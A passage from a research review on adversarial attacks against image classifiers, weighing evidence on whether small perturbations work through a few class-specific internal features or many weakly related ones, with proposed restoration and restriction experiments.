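A count also doesn't show whether the extra features are related to the classes, and neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues report how those features respond to ordinary pictures of each class. Judging this by a feature's appearance is unreliable. Researchers usually name a feature after the patches where it is strongest, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) showed that those patches are often not what activates it, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole picture. One feature that seemed to detect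 open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, and was closer to "roaring face". A feature that looks random in an attacked picture may therefore have a clear but unrecognised relation to the class.

Finally, the SAE may represent attacked pictures with the wrong features. It learns which combinations of features occur in ordinary pictures, and an attack can produce activations that no ordinary picture would. PGD appears to have done this in ResNet-18. The standard errors that Gorton and Lewis report imply that the stage 4 count has a standard deviation of about 22 across clean images, so the average under PGD is roughly ten standard deviations above the clean average. With activations this unusual, an SAE may need many features to approximate what the network processes as one change. The reconstruction check in CLIP only partly addresses this problem, because an SAE can preserve the attack's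 effect and still divide it among the wrong features.

### Restoring features to their clean values

Researchers could settle the question of cause with activation patching, which means resetting features to their values in the clean image instead of counting them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this works best when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, and a picture and its attacked version are an unusually good pair because every object is still in the same place. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the part being reset can be as large as a layer or as small as a single neuron. To test the diffuse account, researchers should reset a group of SAE features.

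Let aⱼ(x) be the strength of feature j in the clean picture, aⱼ(x′) its strength in the attacked picture and vⱼ its direction. Restoring a group of features G changes the attacked activations h(x′) to

h_G = h(x′) + Σ (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x′)) vⱼ

where the sum runs over the features in G. The formula adds only the differences, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays as the attack left it. The remaining layers then compute new class scores from h_G. If m is the lead of "panda" over "gibbon", the effect of restoring G is

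R(G) = (m_G − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

R is 0 if the restoration has no effect and 1 if it brings back all of the original lead. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses the same normalised score for a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

An example with invented numbers shows why the researcher should report R as well as the label. Suppose that "panda" leads by 4 in the clean picture and trails by 2 in the attacked one, a change of 6. Restoring 20 class-specific features gives "panda" a lead of 0.4, so R is 0.4. Restoring 2,000 weakly related features gives it a lead of 1, so R is 0.5. The label returns in both cases, because restoring any group with an R above one third is enough to bring it back. A researcher who restored only one of these groups and checked only the label would therefore conclude that this group caused the error, whichever group it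 was.

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) found this kind of overlap. It restored the clean output of one branch of the network at a time, at four places. Among perturbations that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, restoring a single branch brought back the original wrong answer in 68% to 79% of cases, depending on the place. These rates add up to far more than 100%, so more than one restoration would often have worked. The paper concludes that restoring a branch can be sufficient, but it does not conclude that either branch is the dominant cause.

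A failed restoration is equally ambiguous. Restoring any single feature would have almost no effect in a diffuse attack, where many features together cause the error, or in a narrow attack with several redundant routes to the wrong label. The researcher therefore has to restore features cumulatively, starting with those that contribute most, and plot R against the number restored. A steep curve indicates a narrow attack, while a slow climb over thousands of features indicates a diffuse one.

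Running the test in reverse helps with redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains that the two directions of patching distinguish what is necessary from what is sufficient. Restoring clean values in the attacked run shows whether the error depends on the changed features, while inserting attacked values into the clean run shows whether those changes alone can produce the error. If inserting only the weakly related features makes the model label a clean panda image "gibbon", and inserting only the class-specific features does not, the result strongly supports the diffuse account.

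Both directions need a control group, such as random features whose changes have the same total size. Otherwise, a group of 2,000 features might have a larger effect than a group of 20 only because restoring it undoes more of the perturbation. The researcher also needs to separately restore the part of the activations that the SAE missed, since a large effect there would mean that neither group explains the attack.

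Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues ran this test, but other researchers have already edited SAE features, so the tools for a restoration test on attacked photographs exist. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds an SAE with named concepts that a user can edit to correct a classifier's mistakes. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) suppresses one feature in a robot's control model when it detects an adversarial patch.

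### Feature counts at several budgets

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that runs one attack at several budgets and measures how many internal features change or matter at each, but two papers report related measurements. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP's final summary of a picture moves further from the clean one as the budget grows, but the size of that movement does not show how many features produced it. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared SAE features in clean and degraded pictures. They used blur and random noise instead of attacks, and measured the overall similarity of the features, not their number.

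The claim that an attack spreads over more features as the budget shrinks has therefore not been tested directly inside a trained network. Rerunning the ResNet-18 experiment at 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would be easy, but raw counts would probably rise with the budget even if each feature's share of the effect stayed the same.

The restoration test can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 1,000 features contribute equally to an attack on a picture where "panda" leads by 4. At a small budget, the attack changes the lead by 4.4 and barely succeeds, so restoring 91 features brings the label back. At twice the budget, it changes the lead by 8.8, and 546 features must be restored. That number has risen sixfold, but the effective number of features is 1,000 at both budgets. A sweep should therefore compare effective numbers on the same set of pictures at every budget.

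## Named concepts and single units tracked during an attack

The narrow account holds that a perturbation works by switching a few class-specific features on or off. The best evidence for it comes from studies that track features with known meanings during an attack. Several groups have observed this switching, mostly near the end of the network.

### From lemon to tomato

*Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* describes attacks on a classifier trained to recognise 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on top of CLIP's image encoder, whose weights were kept fixed. Two annotators labelled the pictures by colour, shape and background, and the researchers used 2,579 of them to train linear probes and 336 to test them. They then ran FGSM repeatedly towards a chosen label and recorded the probes' outputs at each step.

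Pushing a lemon towards "tomato" gradually lowered the output of the "ovaloid" probe in layer 11, the encoder's last, and raised that of the "sphere" probe. The "sphere" output did not change in layers 0 and 6. Pushing a lemon towards "banana" did not change the "yellow" output in any layer shown. The attack therefore seemed to change the shapes that distinguish two classes but not the colour they share, as the narrow account predicts.

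The budget was 3, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, since the researchers describe such attacks as invisible to the eye. A budget of 3/255 is small enough to be relevant to the claim.

The researchers call their results preliminary and are not fully confident that the probes measure the concepts they are named after. Their colour probes worked about equally well in all layers, but the "sphere" probe worked better in later ones, which they suspect could be an artefact of the labelling. Some concepts also nearly coincide with classes, as "pulp" does with "orange or lemon". A "sphere" probe trained on fruit may similarly have learned to detect tomatoes and a few other round classes. Since the classifier uses the encoder's final output, any successful attack has to make that output more tomato-like, so the probe's score would rise whether it detects roundness or those classes.

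Although the probe outputs in layers 0 and 6 didn't change, the perturbation must have passed through both layers in some form, because pixels can affect layer 11 only through the layers before it. If the "sphere" probe works in layer 6, the perturbation passed through other, unlabelled features there, and their number is unknown. The probe outputs are also probabilities, which can hide small shifts in the raw score. If the raw score rises from −5 to −3, the probability rises from 0.7% to 4.7%, which looks almost flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

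### The units that change most

Earlier studies followed single units. In an image network, a unit is one filter in a layer, and it maps how strongly each part of the picture matches the filter's pattern. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They named each unit by comparing where it was most active with where a separate program found each of 1,825 concepts. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training pictures had no object labels.

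Switching units off showed which ones each class depends on. The network scored 81.4% on a balanced test of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%. Switching off the four most important units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. With only those 20 left on, the network still scored 77.7%. The other classes followed the same pattern, so the network relies mainly on a few units in this layer to recognize any one class.

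Next, they attacked a picture of a ski resort to make the network classify it as a bedroom. They used the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label. The attack weakened the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened units for beds, sofas and people's heads where the picture contained none. Across 1,000 pictures and various target classes, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class or the target.

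This is good evidence that attacks change class-specific features, because Bau and colleagues had measured the units' importance by intervening in the network, and the pattern held over many images. But the units that change most may not produce most of the effect. The common form of C&W penalises the L2 length of the perturbation, which favours moving features in proportion to their weights. The most important units would therefore move furthest even if the attack depended heavily on the others.

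For example, suppose the four most important units for each of two classes have a weight of 1 and the remaining 504 units have a weight of 1/8. If an attacker could move the units directly, each of the 504 would move an eighth as far as an important unit and contribute 1/64 as much. Together they would contribute about 7.9, compared with 8 from the important units. A chart of the changes would show eight tall bars and 504 short ones, even though the short ones supplied about half the effect. Real attackers control only pixels, so the proportions would differ, but this kind of chart still can't show whether an attack is narrow or mixed.

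In the switching-off test, ski resorts remained recognisable without the other 492 units. This may not answer the objection, because Bau and colleagues ran the test on ordinary pictures, where small contributions from many units tend to cancel. An attack can make those contributions all add up in the same direction.

### Promotion and suppression

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, asked whether attacks work by lowering the original class's score or by raising the target's. They made 5,000 attacked pictures with each of four attacks on two ImageNet networks. They removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13-pixel square at a time and recorded how much the original class's score recovered and the target's fell. They classed a square as promoting if its effect on the target was more than twice its effect on the original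 class, suppressing if it was less than half, and balanced otherwise.

Attacks both suppressed the original class and promoted the target class. When the C&W attack made a network label a picture of a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog", the suppressing squares lay on the dog's face and the promoting squares lay on the area that the network now treated as a bullfrog's face. Xu and colleagues located these areas with class activation maps, which show how much each part of a picture adds to a class score. The match is partly automatic, because the bullfrog map will highlight any place where the attack raised the bullfrog score, whichever features the attack used.

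Xu and colleagues also measured the size of these perturbations, which Bau and colleagues do not report. On a ResNet, C&W changed nearly all of the roughly 268,000 numbers in a picture, but the perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.70. Changing every number by 2/255 would give a length of about 4.1, so the evidence for class-specific change includes attacks with small perturbations. Most of the changes were unnecessary. When Xu and colleagues confined C&W to the most influential squares, it changed about 21,000 numbers and still succeeded every time, with an average length of 0.73.

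They attacked ResNet-152 with PGD and named its units with an earlier version of Bau and colleagues' method. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", airplane units in the last stage weakened and beach units strengthened. A unit for "blue" in an early layer stayed active, since both sky and sea are blue. "Yellow" likewise stayed unchanged between lemon and banana. In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a unit for "orange", the colour of the lamp's light, weakened in the same early layer. Class-related changes can therefore begin well before the last stage.

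Across many pictures, the units that changed most matched named concepts better than randomly chosen units did, especially in the deeper layers. This supports the narrow account less strongly than the examples do, because a unit that detects grass matches a concept well even if grass has nothing to do with either class. The measure also favours large changes. Xu and colleagues counted a unit as active only where its output was in its top 5%, and measured how much that area changed. If a thousand units each rose slightly without reaching that threshold, the measure would show no change.

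They came closest to a causal test when they switched off ten of the 2,048 units in the last layer of ResNet-152, choosing units that were both sensitive to attack and easy to name. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The percentages under attack are based on 1,000 test pictures.

| Units switched off | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
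|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 41.7 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 10 at random | 77.0 | 40.5 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 sensitive, nameable units | 75.9 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 33.6 |

With half a percent of the units switched off, a ten-step attack reversed about 21% of correct answers, down from about 47%. Switching off ten random units made no such difference, so the chosen units evidently contributed much of the attack's effect. With 100 steps, however, PGD still reversed about 56% of correct answers with the chosen units off, compared with 80% when all the units were on. A longer attack can therefore succeed in other ways, which might depend on few units or many.

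Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They do not give the budget or make clear whether PGD attacked the masked network or the original one. The units are also in the last convolutional layer, so changes in ten of them could be the sum of many small changes in earlier layers.

### Later studies of units and directions

Some later studies have the same limitation because they examine only a short list of units. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) displays the 20 units in a layer whose outputs differ most between the clean and attacked pictures. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) uses a form of the lasso to select a sparse set of units for each class, then examines how they respond to attacked pictures. Both methods can reveal a change in a few units, but neither measures changes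 in the units left off the list.

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) analysed the perturbation as a whole and reports that attacks introduce new concepts into a network's features and modify existing ones. It also reports that the perturbation is a sum of component directions, only some of which make the attack succeed. Attacks on the same target class had similar successful components, whatever the attack method or the original class. Bau and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also found that the decisive part of an attack depends on the target.

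Interference would also produce a part of the perturbation that depends only on the target class, so finding such a part doesn't confirm that it consists of the target's own features. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the best perturbation has such a part, yet when directions overlap, it also changes the evidence for many other classes. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether ordinary pictures of the target class also activate the components that make the attack succeed.

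### Target-class features in attacks that transfer

Attacks that have to work on many pictures or many networks provide clearer evidence of real target-class features. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed a single perturbation for each target class that makes a network give that label to most pictures. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these perturbations contained recognisable information about the target class, while perturbations made for one picture usually look chaotic. One likely reason is that a perturbation meant for every picture cannot rely on the details of any one picture.

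Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, studied targeted attacks that transfer from one network to another. They argue that such attacks implant features of the target class, and that success depends on the features' quality and quantity. They measured quality by how closely the network's features for the perturbation alone resembled its average features for real pictures of the target class, and quantity by how much of the picture the network's attention covered.

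Hiding the buttons in a picture of a trench coat made a network change its answer to "lab coat", with 80% confidence. Adding more sea lions to a picture raised its confidence in "sea lion" from 87% to 99%. Both edits changed ordinary visible features, so they show how such features affect a classifier's answer, but not how an imperceptible perturbation works.

Liu and colleagues trained a generator to produce adversarial perturbations, guided by a two-dimensional representation of the target from an image-generating model. During training they hid random blocks of the perturbation, so that the visible parts had to contain enough of the target's features on their own. The resulting patterns included details such as the pointer of a barometer. Perturbations made against Inception-v3 caused ResNet-152 to assign the chosen label to 61.9% of pictures, compared with 42.5% for CGNC, the best earlier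 generator in most of their tests. When they hid blocks CGNC's way instead, the average success rate on other convolutional networks fell by 9.24 percentage points.

The budget in these experiments was 16/255, eight times the 2/255 that Stevinson and colleagues used in their main tests. On images the size of those Xu and colleagues attacked, this budget allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to about 32, more than 40 times the average for C&W. That is enough to draw a faint barometer across the image. An attacker limited to 1/255 may be unable to do this, so these results are weak evidence about the small budgets in the claim.

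They also concern success on other networks. An older attack called Logit, which optimises a separate perturbation for each picture, produced the chosen label 99.6% of the time in Inception-v3 itself but only 1.7% of the time in ResNet-152. An attack can therefore fool one network almost every time without containing target features that another network recognises. Even successful transfer need not depend on real features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that it can also come from overlaps that two networks share.

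### What attacked pictures keep

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, found that a network's inner layers still largely describe the original picture after an attack, which suggests that attacks do not replace most of what the network represents. They used feature inversion, which searches for a picture that would produce a given set of activations. The pictures they recovered from PGD-attacked inputs looked very similar to those recovered from clean ones, even in VGG-16 when PGD had pushed the input towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

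The class scores gave a similar result. Ganeshan and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to push ResNet-152 towards the least likely of its 1,000 classes. Among the images it then misclassified, the new label had ranked 594th on average before the attack, but the original label fell only to about 90th. When they used PGD to raise any other class above the original, the original label fell only to about 22nd. The attacks added evidence for another class and left much of the evidence for the original in place.

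They also tested whether another program could still use the attacked features. The program, Show-and-Tell, is a captioning system whose vision network began as Inception-v3. On a score that compares its captions with people's, it earned 103 for clean pictures, 3 for pure noise, and 48 for pictures that PGD had altered at 8/255 to fool the original Inception-v3. That attack may have been weaker against the captioning system because its vision network had been trained further. When PGD attacked the captioning system directly, the score fell from 95 to 32, still well above the score for noise.

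However, the original content was far from intact. In the activations just before the class scores of ResNet-152, the average cosine distance between clean and attacked pictures ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, depending on PGD's objective. A distance of 0 means that the activations point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are at right angles. The comparison doesn't include the distance between unrelated clean pictures, so it is hard to tell how large these distances are.

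Both accounts predict that much of the content will survive, because an attack either leaves most features unchanged (the narrow account) or changes many of them so slightly that a picture reconstructed from them would look nearly the same (the diffuse account). The results count against a third possibility, that an attack changes a large share of the features by a large amount. They also suggest reading the SAE counts in ResNet-18 cautiously, since the extra features under PGD may have appeared alongside the original ones without replacing them.

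The paper's own attack, which disrupts activations in every layer, reduced the caption score to 5 with the same 8/255 budget, so the small budget does not explain why the original content survives PGD. PGD could have destroyed far more of that content, but changing the label did not require it.

### Both kinds of change in one attack

The probe results are consistent with both accounts being true of the same attack, in different layers. Suppose that 2,000 features in layer 6 have no obvious connection to shape, and that a "sphere" feature in layer 11 adds them up with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. An attack moves each of the 2,000 features by 0.05 in the direction that raises "sphere". No feature in layer 6 changes noticeably, but "sphere" rises by 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5.

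Probes would then show no change in layer 6 and the sudden appearance of "sphere" in layer 11, as they did for the lemon. Resetting "sphere" in layer 11 would undo the whole attack, while resetting 20 of the features in layer 6 would undo 1% of it. The effective number of features would be 1 in layer 11 and 2,000 in layer 6. But the lemon results would look the same if the attack had changed only three or four unlabelled features in layer 6, such as curved outlines, so they aren't evidence for this explanation over one in which few features change.

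A researcher could find out how much the probes miss without naming any more features. Let Δh be the total change that the attack makes to a layer's activations, and let P be the projection onto the directions of all the probes for that layer. Then

Δh = PΔh + (I − P)Δh

where I is the identity, so PΔh is the part of the change that the probes can detect and (I − P)Δh is everything else. The researcher would add each part separately to the clean activations and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If PΔh alone turned the lemon into a tomato and the rest did not, the labelled concepts would be enough to explain the error. If (I − P)Δh alone did so, the attack could succeed without any of the changes that the probes detected. Counting the features in that remainder would still require an SAE or a similar tool.

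Mixed attacks are also possible within a single layer. Suppose that "lemon" leads "tomato" by 6 points and an attack shifts the gap by 7 in favour of "tomato". The loss of "ovaloid" and the rise of "sphere" contribute 1.5 points each, and 400 unlabelled features contribute 0.01 each. The attack needs both the large and the small changes, because "lemon" would still lead by 3 points without the 400 small ones and by 2 without the two large ones. The probes would detect only the two large changes, which fit the classes, so the attack would look narrow to anyone relying on them.

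## Attacks forced to be narrow or to be spread out

The features an attack changed may not be the ones it needed to change, since changing others might have worked just as well. Researchers can test this by restricting the attacker. If attacks must spread over many features, limiting the attacker to a few should make the attack fail or require a larger perturbation. Allowing only slight changes to each feature should have the same effect if attacks must concentrate on a few decisive features. If attacks still succeed under each restriction with little increase in perturbation size, they don't need to be spread out or concentrated, even if unrestricted attacks usually are one or the other.

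Most of these experiments restrict how an attack can change pixels or spatial frequencies, because attackers control those directly. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about features.

### A cap on every pixel value

In a linear model, an attacker with an L1 budget does best by spending all of it on the most influential input. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how far attacks on trained networks depend on such concentration. They kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any single number in the picture:

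‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

A cap of 1 has no effect, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. After every update, they moved the perturbation to the nearest one that satisfied both limits, so the attack could use the budget it saved on one pixel to change others. The budget B was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. They ran three L1 attacks on each of six ordinarily trained networks, for 18 combinations.

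For each combination, they found the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The median of these caps was 8/255 and the highest was 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, although the largest change to any pixel value typically fell by 80%. The table gives some of the results, with success rates in percent.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Lowest cap | Uncapped | Capped |
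|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | APGD-L1 | 2/255 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| ViT, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet | FMN-L1 | 16/255 | 76.0 | 74.0 |

In two rows, the cap appears to help the attack. An uncapped attacker can use every capped perturbation too, so a cap cannot improve the best possible attack. The uncapped search must therefore have missed some perturbations that work. In a check on 700 ImageNet pictures, a capped attack beat the uncapped one by 4 points after one run, but by only 2 points when the researchers kept the best of five runs.

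Shirian and colleagues measured spread by applying the formula for the effective number of features to pixel changes. To rule out a difference in size, they reran the uncapped attack on the same pictures with the same L1 size. For APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the median effective number of pixel values was 1,770 for the capped perturbations and 215 for the uncapped ones. The uncapped attack fooled the network on 97% of the pictures for which the capped attack had succeeded. Nearly all of those pictures therefore have two perturbations of equal L1 size that fool the network, one typically about eight times as spread out as the other.

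Shirian and colleagues conclude that attacks on ordinary networks can still work after losing most of their concentration, though how much they can lose depends on the attack and the network. But an ImageNet picture at the usual input size has about 150,000 numbers, so even the broader perturbations concentrate on roughly 1% of them. A high success rate also doesn't rule out a loss of efficiency, because an attack that shifts the class scores twice as far as necessary could lose almost half its effect and still change every label.

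The results at half the budget suggest that such slack exists. With B at 2 instead of 4, or 10 instead of 20, the attacks needed a looser cap in 10 of the 18 combinations and the same cap in the other 8. The attacks therefore needed at least as much concentration at smaller budgets, the opposite of what the claim predicts for features. Shirian and colleagues think a larger budget may leave more room to redistribute the changes, but do not claim to have shown this.

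Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. Against two transformers trained to resist L∞ attacks, APGD-L1 fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, probably because these networks had learned to withstand small changes to many pixels, so the attack needed large changes to a few. However, SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet transformer at a cap of 4/255. It fooled that network on only 6% of pictures, compared with 21% for APGD-L1, so it may have found only the easiest cases.

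On CIFAR-10, FMN-L1 run without a cap succeeded on 3.8% of pictures after its finished perturbation was clipped to 16/255. When the same cap was enforced throughout the attack, it succeeded on about 92%. The finished perturbation therefore depended on its large changes, but the attack could usually have succeeded without them. Restoration tests resemble this clipping because they reset internal features to their clean values after an attack. They can show that a particular error depended on those features, but not that an attack prevented from changing them would have failed.

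### A handful of numbers in a picture

Sparse attacks limit how many input values may change but usually let each one change by any amount. An early method, SparseFool, used the geometry of the boundary between classes to find such perturbations quickly. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, reports that the changed pixels tended to coincide with meaningful features of the picture. This fits the narrow account, but the evidence is qualitative.

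A newer attack, σ-zero, needs far fewer changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, had to solve the problem that a count of changed numbers gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a number changes at all. They replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each step, the attack cancels every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold if the picture still fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

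On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, σ-zero fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 by changing a median of 5 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in each picture. Changing up to 24 values was enough for 82.6% of the pictures, and up to 50 for 95.9%. These figures include pictures that the network already misclassified, which count as needing no changes. The median for correctly classified pictures is therefore higher, but still no more than 24. Each pixel has three colour values, so five changes could fall on as few as two pixels.

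The search method strongly affects how sparse an attack appears to be. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, σ-zero's median ranged from 11 to 32 changed input values out of 3,072. SparseFool's median was 69 on one of them and at least 3,070 on the other three. Someone using only SparseFool might have concluded that attacks on those three networks have to change nearly every pixel.

These sparse perturbations are small by some norms. Changing five numbers by at most 1 each gives an L2 size of at most about 2.2, compared with about 3 for changing all 150,000 numbers by 2/255. But the L∞ size of the sparse change can be more than 100 times as large.

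A few changed pixels can still affect many features. The first layer of ResNet-18 applies 64 filters to windows of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced two pixels apart. Away from the edges, each pixel lies in 9 to 16 windows, so one colour value feeds into between 576 and 1,024 of the layer's outputs. Five changed values can alter several thousand outputs, which later layers combine over increasingly large areas. Large changes may also push features past thresholds that small changes do not reach, so a sparse attack and an attack at 2/255 could fool the same network through different features. The number of changed inputs, which Cinà and colleagues report, therefore does not show how many features changed.

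### Attacks aimed at single units

An attack can also directly target the activations inside a network. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) studies generators, networks trained to produce a perturbation for any picture. An earlier generator, LTP, was trained to push the activations of one layer of VGG-16 as far as possible from their clean values. Of the layer's 512 units, LTP strongly disrupted only one, moderately disrupted a handful and left 424 largely unaffected. The eight most disrupted units all responded to circular textures, and LTP added a similar pattern of circles to every picture.

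This looks like strong evidence that attacks can be narrow, though LTP's objective encourages narrow attacks by maximising the squared distance between clean and attacked activations. Changing one unit by 10 adds 100 to that distance, whereas changing 100 units by 0.1 each adds only 1. The squared distance is probably not the whole explanation, because another generator, BIA, used cosine similarity and produced nearly the same circles. Small changes in the 424 remaining units could also have contributed to the errors.

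Nakka and Alahi made the aim narrower still. They trained a separate generator for each unit j, which maximised

‖fʲ(x) − fʲ(x′)‖²

where fʲ(x) is the unit's output for the clean picture and fʲ(x′) its output for the attacked one. After brief training of all 512 generators, they fully trained the 40 that transferred best to another network. The budget was 10, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. They then attacked 41 ImageNet networks that had played no part in training the generators. The table shows the average percentage of pictures whose label changed. With several attempts, a picture counts if any one of them worked.

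| Networks attacked | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

The first column of percentages is the fairest comparison with the earlier generators, which had only one attempt. DenseNet121, one of the convolutional networks, had also helped to choose the 40 generators, but choosing them with VGG-16 itself lowered the 40-attempt averages by less than two points.

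An attack aimed at one unit can evidently do well, but it need not change only that unit. The objective does not penalize changes to other units, and a texture strong enough to disrupt one unit will probably disrupt others that respond to similar patterns. Nakka and Alahi count the affected units for LTP but not for NAT. Their budget is also about five times the 2/255 that Stevinson and colleagues used in their main tests.

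The experiment does show that one part of the diffuse account can hold without another. Circles are not evidence for any particular class, and the generators' objective ignores class labels. If most of an attack's effect came from one unit that responds to circles, the attack would be narrow but would still work through a feature only weakly related to the classes.

### Attacks limited to smooth patterns

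Attacks with small budgets seem to depend on fine detail. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Patterns with low spatial frequency vary slowly across the picture, like a gradual change from light to dark, while those with high frequency form edges and fine textures. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) progressively filtered the middle and high frequencies out of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how much CLIP's summary of each picture changed. The summaries changed gradually for clean pictures and for pictures with random noise of up to 4/255, but abruptly for attacked pictures, even with a budget of only 1/255.

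Filtering a finished attack is open to the same objection as clipping one, because the attacker might have used other frequencies if the removed ones had been unavailable. Nie and colleagues therefore also restricted which frequencies the attack could use. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as one that used high frequencies did at 2/255. Attacks can therefore work without fine detail, but this one needed about eight times the budget and left visible waves in the picture.

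Confining an attack to low frequencies may make it harder partly because the attacker has fewer patterns to choose from. If the low band is a circle of radius 30 in the frequency plane of a 224-by-224 picture, it contains about 5.6% of the frequencies. If a linear classifier were equally sensitive to all frequencies, an attacker confined to that band would need a perturbation with about 1/√0.056, or 4.2, times the usual L2 norm. A fair control would confine the attack to a random set of the same number of frequencies.

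Nie and colleagues attribute the effect to CLIP's heavy reliance on middle and high frequencies, which they identify with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Their evidence is that the loss has large gradients at those frequencies. These gradients show that the network is sensitive to patterns at those frequencies, but not that the patterns predict the class in ordinary pictures, so the gradients could equally reflect interference.

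Frequency also does not show how many features an attack uses. A class-specific feature for a zebra's stripes and an interfering feature for brickwork both respond to fine detail. An attack could use high frequencies to change one of these features, or to slightly change thousands of unrelated textures. The result does make it less likely that small-budget attacks work mainly by changing broad shapes or overall colour.

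Attacks of that kind do work without the limit on pixel changes. Nie and colleagues tested one that adjusts the colours of the whole picture with a separate curve for each colour channel. It reduced CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and it remained effective after fine detail was removed.

### Restricting features instead of pixels

Together, these experiments suggest that attacks do not, in general, have to be extremely spread out or extremely concentrated over pixels. Attackers can make either a few large changes or many small ones, unless the norm rules one of these out. A small L∞ budget rules out large changes, so attacks under it have to change many pixels, but not necessarily many features.

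Testing whether they do would require restricting the features themselves, through each feature's approximate contribution to the change in the gap between two class scores:

cⱼ = wⱼ(Jδ)ⱼ

Here J is the Jacobian and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the gap. A researcher could force the attack to spread by requiring every |cⱼ| to stay below a small limit, or force it to be narrow by requiring cⱼ to be zero outside a chosen group. The researcher would then measure how much each restriction raises the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Suppose an unrestricted attack needs an ε of 1/255. If confining the attack to 20 class-specific features raised this to 1.2/255, the attack would hardly need to spread. If the same restriction raised it to 8/255, attacks with small ε would depend on the other features.

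Images have more than enough dimensions for such restrictions. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 activations and the input image has about 150,000 values, so many perturbations should, to first order, change one activation and leave the rest unchanged. Nobody knows whether any of these perturbations is small enough to count as a small-budget attack. Superposition complicates the test because changing one feature can interfere with the readouts of others, and the researcher would have to decide beforehand whether that interference violates the restriction.

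It would be easier to start with the matched perturbations from the capped L1 study. The two perturbations in each pair apply to the same picture and have the same L1 size, but one is spread over far more pixels than the other. If both changed a similar effective number of features, spread over pixels would be a poor guide to spread over features.

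## What trials of defences show

The narrow and diffuse accounts imply different defences. If an attack depends on a few class-specific features, monitoring those features or making them harder to move should stop it. If it depends on many weakly related features, an attacker can still use the rest when a few are protected. Removing the weak features, or reducing their overlap with the directions that decide the class, should then help more.

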